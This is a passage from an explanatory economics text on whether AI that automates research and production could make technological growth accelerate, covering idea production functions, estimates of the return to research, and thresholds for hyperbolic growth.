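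The measurement of capital's role is more solid than the growth forecast. Besiroglu and colleagues assumed a β of 0.5, far below 3.1. If β is 3.1, u and v add up to one, and the population grows by 1 percent a year, then raising capital's share of research from 10 to 35 percent raises technology growth only from 0.33 to 0.36 percent a year. The forecast also takes its v of 0.4 from earlier studies of ordinary research, although Besiroglu and colleagues' own estimates for computer vision are lower. With those estimates, the same formula gives growth of 1.2 to 1.5 percent even if β is 0.5.

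The data also predate today's AI models. They cover research in which people designed image classifiers and computers trained them. Today a model can also write the code and propose the next experiment, so the share of capital in AI research may now be higher. In other fields, that share may be lower than in computer vision, where labeled images were plentiful and researchers could test new designs on a computer. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that computing power may add less where data are scarce, as in the study of protein structures, which laboratories must determine through slow, expensive experiments.

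## What happens if AI does the research but people still make the goods?

If AI did all the research but factories, farms and hospitals still needed as many people as before, the economy would have self-improving capital without self-replicating capital. Whether growth kept accelerating would depend on whether the return to research was above or below one. Estimates for the whole US economy put it below one, in which case the permanent gain in growth would be small. But growth could still be very fast for some years, because the number of AI researchers can increase much faster than the number of human ones.

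### How the loop works

As long as capital and labor are gross complements in production, machines can't raise output for long without more workers or better technology. In the long run, output is therefore proportional (∝) to technology times labor:

Y ∝ A × L

Here A counts the full long-run gain from better technology, including the machines that savers add in response to it. Since capital grows in step with output, K is also proportional to A × L. Trammell and Korinek substitute this into the idea production function, with capital in place of human researchers:

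growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × K^λ

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × (A × L)^λ

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β) × L^λ

Better technology makes the next discovery harder to find, but it also lets the economy produce more machine researchers. The exponent λ − β shows which effect is stronger. Labor remains in the equation because people still make the goods, including the computers, even though they no longer do research.

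The table shows what happens if the workforce stays constant, λ is 1 and technology at first grows by 1 percent a year.

| | λ below β (β = 3) | λ equal to β (β = 1) | λ above β (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of technology | 150 years | 69 years | 59 years |
| Second doubling | 600 years | 69 years | 41 years |
| Third doubling | 2,400 years | 69 years | 29 years |
| Type of growth | slows toward zero | exponential | hyperbolic, infinite after 200 years |

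When λ is below β, the growing difficulty of research outweighs the extra machines, and growth fades. When the two are equal, these effects cancel and technology grows at a constant rate, or at a rising rate if the workforce is growing. When λ is above β, each advance makes possible more than enough research to produce the next one, and growth accelerates without limit. The threshold is therefore r = 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research.

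An economy above the threshold may still take a long time to reach fast growth. In the last column, after a century, technology is growing by only 2 percent a year.

### The permanent gain is small and slow to arrive

With a return of one third, the usual estimate for the US economy, growth can last only if the workforce keeps growing. Research effort now grows with output, as the computing part of it did in the model by Besiroglu and colleagues, so steady growth requires

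β × growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of A + population growth)

growth rate of A = r / (1 − r) × population growth

If the population grows by 1 percent a year and r is one third, technology grows by 0.5 percent a year, compared with 0.33 percent when people do the research. The extra growth comes from feedback between technology and research. Population growth alone raises technology by 0.33 percent a year. That makes the economy richer and adds 0.33 percent to research effort, which raises technology by another 0.11 percent, and so on. The increases, 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …, add up to half a percent.

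One estimate, which corrects for differences in researchers' ability, puts the return at 0.6. Long-run growth would then rise from 0.6 to 1.5 percent a year. With a return of 0.9, it would rise from 0.9 to 9 percent. If the true return is close to one, a small error in measuring it changes the forecast greatly.

Growth also takes a long time to reach these long-run rates. Suppose λ is 1 and the machines at first do as much research as the people they replace. After a century, technology growth has risen only from 0.33 to 0.42 percent a year if r is one third, and from 0.6 to 0.97 percent if r is three fifths. For people alive when machines take over research, the number of machine researchers and how quickly it grows matter much more than the long-run rates.

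### How many researchers could today's chips run?

The calculation so far assumes that research capital grows only as fast as output, but computing power has grown far faster. Trammell and Korinek estimate how many human brains the world's Nvidia chips could match in computing power, using Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, these chips could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations per second at the end of 2024, and the total had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that pace, it would have reached roughly 10^22 by early 2026, enough for 10 million virtual researchers.

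Ten million virtual researchers would be about as many as there are human researchers in the world, and the number would double every ten months. But the estimate assumes software as capable and efficient as the brain. If each virtual researcher needed ten times as much computing, the same chips would support only 1 million. At the same rate of growth, it would take 33 months to reach 10 million.

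Most chips are also used for other work. If 5 percent of them were used for research, the number of virtual researchers would start at 500,000 and take more than three and a half years to match the number of human researchers. Until then, the total research workforce would grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

More recent figures suggest that a ten-month doubling time is still realistic. Epoch AI finds that total computing capacity from all major chip designers has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But it also reports that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If these additions keep growing at the current rate, total capacity will eventually double about every nine months.

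The number of operations per second may also be a poor measure of how many AI agents the chips can run, because memory and the connections between chips matter too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### A surge in growth, and how it ends

To see what such growth in research effort could do, suppose machines already do nearly all research, their number doubles every ten months, and technology is growing by 1 percent a year. The idea production function implies that the growth rate of technology itself changes as follows:

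percentage change in the growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of research effort − β × growth rate of A

Doubling every ten months is a continuous rate of 83 percent a year. If λ is 1 and β is 3, the growth rate of technology at first grows at 83 − 3 = 80 percent a year. As technology advances faster, new ideas become harder to find more quickly, which slows this rise. The growth rate levels off at 83/3 = 28 percent a year, or 32 percent with compounding. It follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve and reaches about 14 percent after four years.

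The surge can last only while computing grows faster than the economy. Trammell and Korinek note that spending on information processing equipment is less than 2 percent of US GDP, so it has room to rise. But if the price of computing stayed the same, doubling the amount of computing every ten months would raise spending from 2 to 20 percent of today's GDP in 33 months, and to 100 percent in 56 months. Falling computing prices, growing output, and moving chips from other uses into research would all extend the surge.

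In the table, the boom lasts five years, after which computing grows only as fast as output. Population grows by 1 percent a year, and output responds immediately to better technology. The second column has the same return to research, one third, but half the λ and half the β. The figures in brackets give the level of technology, which starts at 1.

| Years after the surge begins | λ = 1, β = 3: growth of technology (level) | λ = 0.5, β = 1.5: growth of technology (level) |
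|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% (1.00) | 1.0% (1.00) |
| 2 | 4.6% (1.05) | 2.2% (1.03) |
| 4 | 14.2% (1.25) | 4.6% (1.10) |
| 5 | 19.6% (1.48) | 6.4% (1.16) |
| 10 | 6.8% (2.6) | 4.9% (1.5) |
| 20 | 3.1% (4.0) | 3.5% (2.3) |
| 50 | 1.3% (7.2) | 1.9% (4.9) |
| Long run | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With the lower λ, growth accelerates half as fast. It would take eight years instead of four to reach 14 percent, but the boom ends after five, so growth peaks at about 6 percent instead of 20. It then falls more slowly, because the difficulty of finding ideas rises more slowly.

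The return to research therefore determines how fast technology eventually grows, but not how large a temporary surge would be. To estimate the size of the surge, economists need to know λ and β separately. Trammell and Korinek point out that the best-known estimate gives only their ratio, so both could be high or both could be low.

Output would respond more slowly than the table assumes. People would still have to build the new machines, install them and learn to use them, and they would have little time to do so with technology improving by 20 percent each year.

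### Why machine research may scale differently

The return to research has been measured for human researchers, and λ and β may differ for machines. To expand human research, a laboratory has to hire more people, who can exchange ideas only through speech and writing. With machines, it could build a larger system whose parts share information quickly. Trammell and Korinek think the returns to extra research could then diminish more slowly, or even increase, which would mean a higher λ. They compare this to population growth, whose benefits people would underestimate if they imagined everyone living on a separate farm, unable to gather in laboratories and cities.

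Larger systems might also lower β. If new ideas come from combining old ones, as in the models by Agrawal and colleagues, ideas may get harder to find partly because a human brain can consider only a few at once. An AI system that grew along with the stock of ideas would be less limited in this way.

Machines could also expand research without lowering the average ability of researchers. If the most able people become researchers first, those who join later are less able on average, but an AI developer can run many copies of its best model. The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate that the return to research would be about three fifths if average ability didn't fall. If falling ability explains the whole gap between their figure and one third, increasing the human research workforce by 1 percent has increased effective research by only about 0.56 percent.

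Copies of one excellent researcher tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI models vary much less in their thinking than the members of a human team of the same size, which Trammell calls a severe limitation. But developers can change an artificial neural network far more easily than anyone can change a brain, so teams of AI researchers could eventually become more diverse than human ones.

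Trammell also expects machines to be easier to coordinate. New copies can start with everything the others know, share code and experimental records without years of training, and presumably won't leave to found a competitor. These advantages could greatly raise research productivity when machines replace people, but a one-time increase, unlike a higher λ, doesn't change the long-run growth rate. If λ is 1 and β is 3, doubling research productivity once eventually raises technology by 41 percent when machines do the research, compared with 26 percent when people do. The gain is larger with machines because better technology raises output, which funds more machine researchers.

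None of these arguments shows that the return for the whole economy would exceed one. Returns may be higher in particular fields, and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models loops in which AI improves its own software and chips. However, Trammell argues that current technology limits how many researchers can usefully work at once, and Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which weaker incentives to innovate make growth slower.

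Machine researchers might also run short of practical experience. Engineers learn from how engines fail in use, and doctors from how patients respond to treatment. Trammell and Korinek suggest that even many virtual Einsteins could be slowed by a lack of this information, which grows with economic activity rather than with computing power. In that case the threshold for lasting acceleration would stay the same, because the derivation already assumes that research effort grows with output. But most of the surge would disappear, since output cannot double every ten months while people still make the goods.

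### How a temporary surge could have permanent effects

If the surge does happen, AI that does research could also work on automating production, so people may not remain the only ones who can make the goods. Trammell and Korinek therefore think the acceleration could become permanent in practice, even though it would be temporary if only research were automated.

In the example with λ at 1, technology improves by 48 percent in the five years of the boom. The same improvement would take about 40 years at the old pace of 1 percent a year. If robots able to do all production work were 40 years away at that pace, and robotics advanced in line with technology as a whole, they would arrive after about five years. With λ at 0.5, they would arrive after about nine.

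## How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

When machines do the research and people make the goods, growth keeps accelerating only if the return to research is above one. Economists' estimates range from about one third for the whole US economy to about five for computer chips. Fields differ, but much of this spread comes from differences in what economists count as research and as progress.

### Dividing progress by effort

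On a steady growth path, technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, so the return to research is

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

If research effort grows by 4 percent a year and technology by 1 percent, the return is one quarter. The faster effort must grow to keep technology advancing at the same pace, the faster ideas are getting harder to find.

Growth isn't always steady, so economists also track research productivity, which is the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. If λ is 1, the idea production function makes research productivity proportional to A^(−β). Therefore

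β = rate at which research productivity falls / growth rate of A

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to the US economy and to a range of industries, products and firms. To measure research effort in the whole economy, it divides spending on intellectual property products, which include research and software, by the average earnings of college-educated men. This gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired.

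By this measure, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Growth slowed over the same period, so research productivity fell by a larger factor, 41, or about 5.1 percent a year. Technology grew by about 1.65 percent a year. Dividing 5.1 by 1.65 gives a β of about 3.1, and the return is 1/3.1, or 0.32. Dividing the growth of technology by the growth of effort would give 0.38, which is too high because it ignores the slowdown.

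The same method gives a very different result for computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 43 years, that is an increase of 6.7 percent a year, so the return is 35/6.7, or about 5. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but chips improved so much that each doubling of the transistor count made further progress only slightly harder.

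### Harder by what standard?

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned whether "harder" is the right word. Bloom and colleagues say ideas are getting harder to find when a fixed number of researchers can't keep technology growing at a constant *percentage* rate. The commentator asked why that should be the benchmark. If a team adds the same absolute amount every year, the percentage growth rate also falls, but few people would say the team's work had become harder.

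The idea production function can answer this objection because it also gives the absolute improvement per year, which is proportional to A^(1−β). For the US economy, with a β of 3.1, the same researchers add less than a quarter as much to technology each year once it has doubled, so ideas are getting harder to find in both absolute and percentage terms. For chips, with a β of 0.2, the same team would add 74 percent more transistors each year once density had doubled, although the percentage growth rate would be 13 percent lower.

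Bloom and colleagues use the percentage standard because many growth models treat the long-run growth rate as the number of researchers times their productivity. The thresholds for accelerating growth also concern percentage rates, so the objection affects how the finding is described more than how it is used.

### Has the average researcher become less able?

A simple count of researchers gives new researchers the same weight as existing ones. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that this overstates the growth in research effort, because researchers' average ability has fallen as research has expanded. The decline ends once the share of workers who do research stops growing, so it shouldn't be counted as a permanent reason that ideas are harder to find.

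Dividing spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. When the average researcher becomes less able, average pay also falls, so the result still measures the number of people instead of the amount of ability.

Between 1960 and 2017, the number of US researchers rose more than sixfold, and their share of the labor force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. The share of workers with a college degree rose from about 10 to 37 percent. Since nobody records research ability directly, Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. If the most able people go to college first, graduates' abilities should vary more as more people attend, and so should their pay, which did become more unequal.

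They also compared people who changed jobs with those who did not. Researchers who left research earned about 8 percent less than those who stayed. Graduates who moved into research earned about 20 percent more than those who remained in other work. People on the border between the two kinds of work therefore seem less able than the typical researcher but more able than the typical graduate outside research.

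From this evidence, their model infers that average ability fell by 49 percent, or about 1.2 percent a year. Nearly all of the fall comes from the expansion of college education. They take technology growth of 1.5 percent a year and growth in the number of researchers of 2.6 percent, which gives

without the correction: r = 1.5 / 2.6 = 0.58

with the correction: r = 1.5 / (2.6 − 1.2) ≈ 1.1

Their own corrected return is 1.08, 1.85 times the uncorrected one. Multiplying Bloom and colleagues' 0.32 by the same factor gives 0.59. This may be too high, because the correction subtracts a fixed amount from annual effort growth, which makes less difference in Bloom and colleagues' data, where effort grows faster. Subtracting 1.2 percentage points from the 5.1 percent annual fall in research productivity in their data raises the return only to about 0.42.

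The result is also sensitive to the inputs. A sixfold increase over 57 years is 3.1 percent a year, not 2.6 percent. At the higher rate, the return would be 0.48 before the correction and 0.76 after it. In an earlier draft, from May 2024, Ekerdt and Wu estimated a 60 percent fall in ability and a 2.6-fold increase in the return, which would raise the return to about 1.5. Falling ability has therefore quite likely lowered the measured return, but it is much less certain that the true return is above one.

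The model attributes all of the growth in pay inequality among graduates to differences in ability. If pay became more unequal for other reasons, ability fell by less and the return is lower. Other evidence does point toward falling ability. In an appendix from July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu compare test scores of two generations of Americans and find that scores became lower and more varied among scientists and engineers but not among other workers. They also find that inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 42 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year, the field and the number of coauthors.

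But the patent evidence has another explanation. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers may have to spend longer learning before they can contribute. In that case their lower output is part of what makes ideas harder to find, and correcting for it would overstate the return.

Ekerdt and Wu also list earlier estimates by Charles Jones, by John Fernald and Jones, and by Michael Peters. The table converts them all to the same terms, assuming that λ is 1.

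| Estimate | β | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Jones (2002), three values | 3.0, 5 and 20 | 0.33, 0.20 and 0.05 |
| Fernald and Jones (2014) | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| Bloom and colleagues | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Ekerdt and Wu, before correcting for ability | 1.7 | 0.58 |
| Ekerdt and Wu, after correcting for ability | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| Peters (2019) | 0.12 | 8.3 |

Peters reached a far higher figure with a model of regional growth and data from Germany, where millions of people expelled from eastern Europe settled after the Second World War. If that figure applied to a whole country, permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise technology more than 300-fold, though only over many centuries. But a region that gains people can also attract firms and borrow ideas from elsewhere, so the result is weak evidence about the return to a nation's research.

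### Estimates for software

Software matters because AI could improve the programs it runs on without waiting for new factories. Progress is also easier to measure in software than in the economy at large. For example, researchers can have two chess engines play each other on the same hardware and work out how much less computing the newer one needs to play equally well.

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed methods for estimating idea production functions and applied them to several cases, including software. They estimated that the return for chess engines is near one, so a modest error could place it on either side of the threshold. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that the return for AI software is above one.

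Ideas can keep getting harder to find even when the return is above one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that in both of these studies, progress would still slow if research effort stayed constant. Progress could accelerate only if better software supplied more research effort, as it would if AI did the research.

The estimate for AI depends heavily on what counts as effort. According to Cunningham and colleagues, between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. That is a 2.5-fold gain every year. Suppose that the number of researchers doubled each year, and that the computing available for experiments grew 3.3-fold, as the world's total AI computing capacity has since 2022. The return would then be as follows:

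| What counts as research effort | Growth of effort per year | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 2-fold | 1.35 |
| Researchers and computing, weighted equally | 2.6-fold | 0.99 |
| Computing only | 3.3-fold | 0.78 |

These growth rates are only illustrative, but the same record of progress can yield a return above or below one. Leaving out experimental computing makes the return look too high if computing grew faster than the number of researchers. Ho and Parker Whitfill have since drawn attention to experimental computing, which could slow research if human or AI researchers can't do without it.

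Research may also not account for all of the measured progress. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations on small models and added published estimates for others, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the computing used in training.

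Progress in algorithms has therefore depended on larger training runs as well as on research. On a logarithmic scale, a 100-fold gain is less than half of a 22,000-fold gain. If the same proportion applied to the 700-fold gain since 2019, the return in the first row of the table would fall from 1.35 to about 0.6. The lower figure matters most for a laboratory that tries to improve its software without more computing power. A laboratory whose training runs keep growing can still get the gains that depend on scale.

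### What else could shift the estimates

Industries benefit from each other's research. Chipmakers, for example, have relied on lasers, chemicals and design software that others helped to develop. If a third of the growth in transistor density came from outside research, the return to the chipmakers' own research would be about 3.4 instead of 5. Estimates for single industries therefore probably overstate what those industries could achieve alone. But they also leave out how an industry's discoveries help everyone else, so they can understate its contribution to the economy's growth.

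American firms also use discoveries made abroad. Leaving out foreign research doesn't bias the estimate if foreign research grew at the same rate as American research, because the estimate depends only on how fast research effort grew. If foreign research grew faster, the true return for the United States is lower than the measured one.

Similarly, research that official surveys miss biases the measured return only if its share of all research changes. Missing half of all research every year, for example, would not change the return. Ekerdt and Wu note that firms outside manufacturing report only 30 percent of US research and development, and that Walmart has reported none despite a history of rapid growth. If uncounted research grew more slowly than the rest, the measured return is too low, and if it grew faster, the measured return is too high. The measured return is also too low if official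 statistics increasingly miss improvements in the quality of goods, because technology has then grown faster than they show.

The unit in which economists measure technology can change the return, even when the data are perfect. Suppose a chip's usefulness for research grows only with the square root of its number of transistors. Measuring usefulness instead of transistors then lowers the return from 5 to 2.5. To find out whether machine research can sustain itself, economists need to measure technology by how much additional research it makes possible.

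### Why history reveals only a ratio

Even perfect measurements of steady growth couldn't separate λ from β. If research effort grows by 3.1 percent a year and technology by 1 percent, a λ of 1 with a β of 3.1 fits the record exactly, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.55. The return is 0.32 in both cases, so not knowing λ and β separately doesn't bias the estimate of the return.

A sudden change in research effort could distinguish the two cases. If effort doubled overnight, the pace of discovery would double with a λ of 1 but rise by only 41 percent with a λ of 0.5. By the time technology was 10 percent higher, discovery would be 49 percent faster than before the doubling in the first case and 22 percent faster in the second. In both cases, technology would end up 25 percent higher than without the doubling. But research budgets seldom change so suddenly, and new projects can take years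 to yield measurable results.

In such data, the duplicated work behind a low λ can look like a fall in researchers' average ability, because both make extra researchers less productive. Ekerdt and Wu separate the two by noting that average ability depends on the *share* of people who do research, while duplication depends on their *number*. If a country's population and its research workforce both doubled, average ability would stay the same but duplication would increase. Estimates of the long-run return should therefore include duplication but not falling ability.

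AI companies have some of the data that could narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models that help with research.

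## What happens if AI does both the research and the production?

Standard growth models predict that growth would keep accelerating if machines did all the research and all the production, no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find. If machines did only the production, people would still set the pace of research, and if they did only the research, the supply of workers would limit how many machines the economy could build. Machines that did both could multiply without workers, and their growing number would supply the research effort that progress requires.

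### When machines do all the work

Leave land aside for now. As in the AK model, output is A × K, and the stock of machines grows as follows:

growth rate of K = s × A − d

The machines now also do the research. If research effort grows at a steady rate, technology grows r times as fast, where r is the return to research. Machine research effort can grow as fast as the number of machines. Technology lags a little when effort accelerates, but as a first approximation

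growth rate of A = r × (s × A − d)

The growth rate of technology now rises with the level of technology, which makes growth hyperbolic. With the earlier assumptions about saving and wear, machines that at first yield a third of their value, and a return of 0.32, the number of machines grows by 3.3 percent a year and technology by 1.1 percent. Once technology has doubled, machines grow by 11.7 percent and technology by 3.7 percent. After another doubling, the rates are 28 and 9 percent.

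A lower return would delay the acceleration but couldn't prevent it. With a return of 0.05, technology would at first grow by only 0.17 percent a year, but each improvement would still speed up the next. Trammell (2023) points out in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* that this result follows from the equations of Aghion, Jones and Jones and could have been their main finding, although they never quite state it.

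Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, as in double-exponential growth. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth. According to Aghion and colleagues, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge seems to have expected a Type II technological "singularity", while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted one around 2045, seems to have expected Type I.

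Automating production alone leads to a Type I explosion. Trammell notes that this is true even if the number of human researchers never grows. Technology then improves more and more slowly, but it never stops, and every improvement lets the machines multiply faster.

### When machines do part of the work

An economy could also pass the threshold for hyperbolic growth before machines do everything. To find that threshold, Trammell and Korinek assume that the workforce is constant and that capital and labor combine in Cobb-Douglas form, both in production and in research:

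Y ∝ A × K^α

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × K^ξ

The exponent ξ (xi) is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when capital increases by 1 percent. It equals λ if machines do all the research, and half of λ if they do half of it.

Better technology raises output, and people save part of the extra output as capital. If capital grows in step with output, then

K ∝ A × K^α

K ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

The extra capital does more research. Putting this expression for K into the equation for research gives

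growth rate of A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent on A is positive:

ξ/(1 − α) > β

The left side measures how much an improvement in technology speeds up research by paying for more machines. The right side measures how much it slows research by making new ideas harder to find. Suppose machines do all the research, λ is 1 and β is 3.1. If capital's share of production is 0.4, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output and capital by 1.7 percent. The extra capital speeds up research by 1.7 percent, but the greater difficulty of finding ideas slows it by 3.1 percent, so growth fades. If capital's share is 0.7, the same improvement raises capital by 3.3 percent, just enough to outweigh the 3.1 percent slowdown.

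Dividing both sides by β gives what Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, calls the loop gain:

loop gain = 1/(1 − α) × ξ/β

The gain is the percentage by which capital eventually rises when technology improves by 1 percent, multiplied by the percentage by which technology eventually improves when capital rises by 1 percent. With a capital share of 0.4, the gain is 0.54, so a 1 percent improvement in technology leads to a further 0.54 percent, then 0.29 percent and so on, for a total of about 2.2 percent. With a capital share of 0.7, the gain is 1.08, so each round is larger than the last and the total has no limit.

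The derivation takes a shortcut, because capital falls behind output when growth accelerates, but the threshold still holds. Aghion and colleagues published a proof in 2019, and Trammell found and corrected an error in it. In December 2025, Jones asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for a simpler proof and got one. The simpler proof confirms that output becomes infinite at a finite date whenever the loop gain is above one. It also shows that wear doesn't change the threshold, because losses from wear rise only in proportion to the stock of machines, while the gains from the loop rise faster.

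The saving rate doesn't appear in the condition either. If people always save the same fraction of output, that fraction affects when growth takes off but not whether it does. Seth Benzell, who reviewed the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, objected that they had no good reason to assume constant saving. In Benzell's own models, young workers save out of their wages, and automation can shrink those wages so much that saving and output fall. The loop would then break at the step where extra output becomes capital.

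### The same condition in terms of returns to scale

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach the same threshold by a different route. They ask how much output rises when an economy increases only the inputs it can accumulate, meaning those that people can produce by investing. If AI can replace workers, these inputs include labor. Growth becomes hyperbolic if

return to research + returns to scale on accumulable inputs > 1

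The second term is the percentage by which output rises when all accumulable inputs rise by 1 percent. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, it is α. When machines do all the research, ξ equals λ, and Trammell and Korinek's condition becomes λ/β > 1 − α, which is the same as r + α > 1.

With a return to research of 0.32, the second term only has to exceed 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu think it is probably much higher. A country that copied every factory, worker and power plant should be able to produce twice as much, which would put the term at one. Land and other inputs that nobody can copy would lower it, but the term would fall below 0.68 only if they accounted for about a third of production.

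Self-improvement adds to the output-side effect. Without self-improvement, accumulation alone has to sustain growth, which requires returns to scale of one. Research can make up for returns that fall short of one by up to 0.32.

### How much automation is enough?

Suppose workers receive 60 percent of income, so that α is 0.4 before AI arrives. If AI takes over a fraction f of labor's tasks in production, and these tasks also combine in Cobb-Douglas form, the capital share rises to

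α = 0.4 + 0.6 × f

If machines do a fraction q of the research, ξ is q × λ, and the condition for hyperbolic growth becomes

q × r > 0.6 × (1 − f)

The table gives f, the fraction of labor's tasks in production that machines must take over. When machines do all the research and the return is 0.32, f must be at least 1 − 0.32/0.6, or 47 percent. If people still do all the research, automating even 99 percent of labor's tasks in production only raises growth to a higher constant rate.

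| Share of research that machines do | Return to research of 0.32 | Return to research of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (Type I only) | 100% (Type I only) |
| 25% | 87% | 75% |
| 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 75% | 60% | 25% |
| All | 47% | 0% |

A return of 0.6 is close to the estimate that allows for the falling ability of researchers. At this value, automated research by itself is just enough to keep technology growing at a constant rate with a constant population. Any further automation of production would make growth hyperbolic.

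These figures assume, as Erdil and Besiroglu do, that the estimated returns measure only the immediate gain from better technology. When people still made the goods, the threshold was a return of one rather than 0.6, because A also included the machines that savers add later. If the estimate of 0.32 already includes those machines, the comparable return is 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.19, and machines would have to take over 68 percent of labor's tasks in production, not 47 percent. A return of 0.6 would become 0.36, and the share needed with full research automation would rise from zero to 40 percent.

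The Cobb-Douglas assumption matters even more. It implies that machines can always at least partly make up for a shortage of human work. If tasks are gross complements, as the historical record suggests, Aghion and colleagues find that growth doesn't explode until machines can do all of them. Automating 47 percent of production would then give only a temporary boost, and growth could keep accelerating only if the return to research exceeded one.

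Aghion and colleagues' example of a singularity without full automation also depends on an optimistic value of β, 0.5. In the example, machines do half of the work in production and half in research, and the loop gain is 2 if output is proportional to A. With a β of 3.1, the loop gain would be only 0.32.

Even after an economy passes the threshold, its growth may speed up only slightly for generations. Suppose machines do all the research and half of labor's tasks in production, which is just above the 47 percent threshold. With the earlier assumptions about saving and wear, and technology at first growing by 1 percent a year, output would grow by 3.3 percent a year at the start and by 3.7 percent a century later. The higher growth at the start would come from automating production, and the research loop would add only 0.4 percentage points over the century.

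### When automation advances step by step

In reality, automation would probably spread through production and research at the same time. Korinek and Suh model this with a single index of how complex a task machines can do. As the index rises, machines take over more tasks in both sectors, though not necessarily at the same pace, since research may contain more of the complex tasks. They prove that output becomes infinite at a finite date once

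share of research tasks automated / [(1 − share of production tasks automated) × β] > 1

This is the loop gain again, with λ set to one. Once the economy crosses the threshold, growth becomes hyperbolic even if automation stops, and further automation only speeds it up.

To keep the proof simple, Korinek and Suh assume that people save a constant fraction of output, that a constant fraction of capital goes to research, and that machines never wear out. They also keep the numbers of production workers and researchers fixed and combine tasks in Cobb-Douglas form. Jones's proof allows machines to wear out. In a simulation, Korinek and Suh let households choose how much to save and use the more general form of production that allows for gross complements. Output still becomes infinite, shortly after the tenth year. That date depends on the speed of automation they chose, so it isn't a forecast.

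### What research adds when land is scarce

In the earlier example with land, where machines receive 95 percent of income, automating production alone eventually raises growth to 20 percent a year. If machines also do research, 1 − α is 0.05 and growth becomes hyperbolic when

ξ/β > 0.05

If production is fully automated and the return to research is 0.32, the economy crosses the threshold when machines do 16 percent of the research. Capital already accounts for up to a fifth of research spending in most fields of US science and engineering, so such an economy might need little or no further automation of research. If machines did all the research, every published estimate of the return would be high enough except the lowest of three values from Jones's 2002 work, which is exactly 0.05.

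The table compares the two cases over time. In both, machines do all the production, land receives 5 percent of income, and technology at first grows by 1 percent a year. In the second column, people expand their research just fast enough to keep technology growing at that rate. In the third column, machines take over all research and at first do as much of it as people did, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1.

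| Years after the switch | Output growth if people do the research | Output growth if machines do the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 25 | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 10.8% |
| 75 | 9.6% | 26% |
| 96 | 11.1% | infinite |
| Long run | 20% | – |

The research loop has little effect for the first 25 years. To keep technology advancing by 1 percent a year, the human research workforce would have to grow at a certain rate, and the number of machines grows only slightly faster than that. The effect becomes large once better technology has made the machines multiply faster.

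A larger research workforce at the start would bring the boom forward by decades. If machines at first did ten times as much research as the people they replaced, growth would reach 20 percent after about 25 years instead of 70, and the equations would give infinite output after about 50 years instead of 96. When people still make the goods, such a jump in research raises the level of technology, but the boost to growth fades. When machines also make the goods, better technology permanently increases the rate at which machines multiply, and the additional machines do more research.

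### When nothing can replace natural resources

So far, machines could partly make up for a shortage of land. Trammell and Korinek also consider the case in which machines and natural resources are gross complements. As machines multiply, resources become the scarce input, and in the long run

Y ∝ Z × W

W is the fixed supply of resources, and Z measures how efficiently the economy uses them. Because resources are fixed, output grows only as fast as research improves Z. Better technology still lets the economy fund more researchers, but it no longer helps the economy produce more from machines alone. As when people made the goods, growth keeps accelerating only if the return to research is above one. With a return of one third, growth eventually slows, even though machines do all the research and production.

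According to Trammell and Korinek, the slowdown would start only when natural resources receive such a large share of income that the economy falls below the threshold for hyperbolic growth. With fully automated research and a return of 0.32, this would happen when their share reaches 32 percent, compared with less than 5 percent today.

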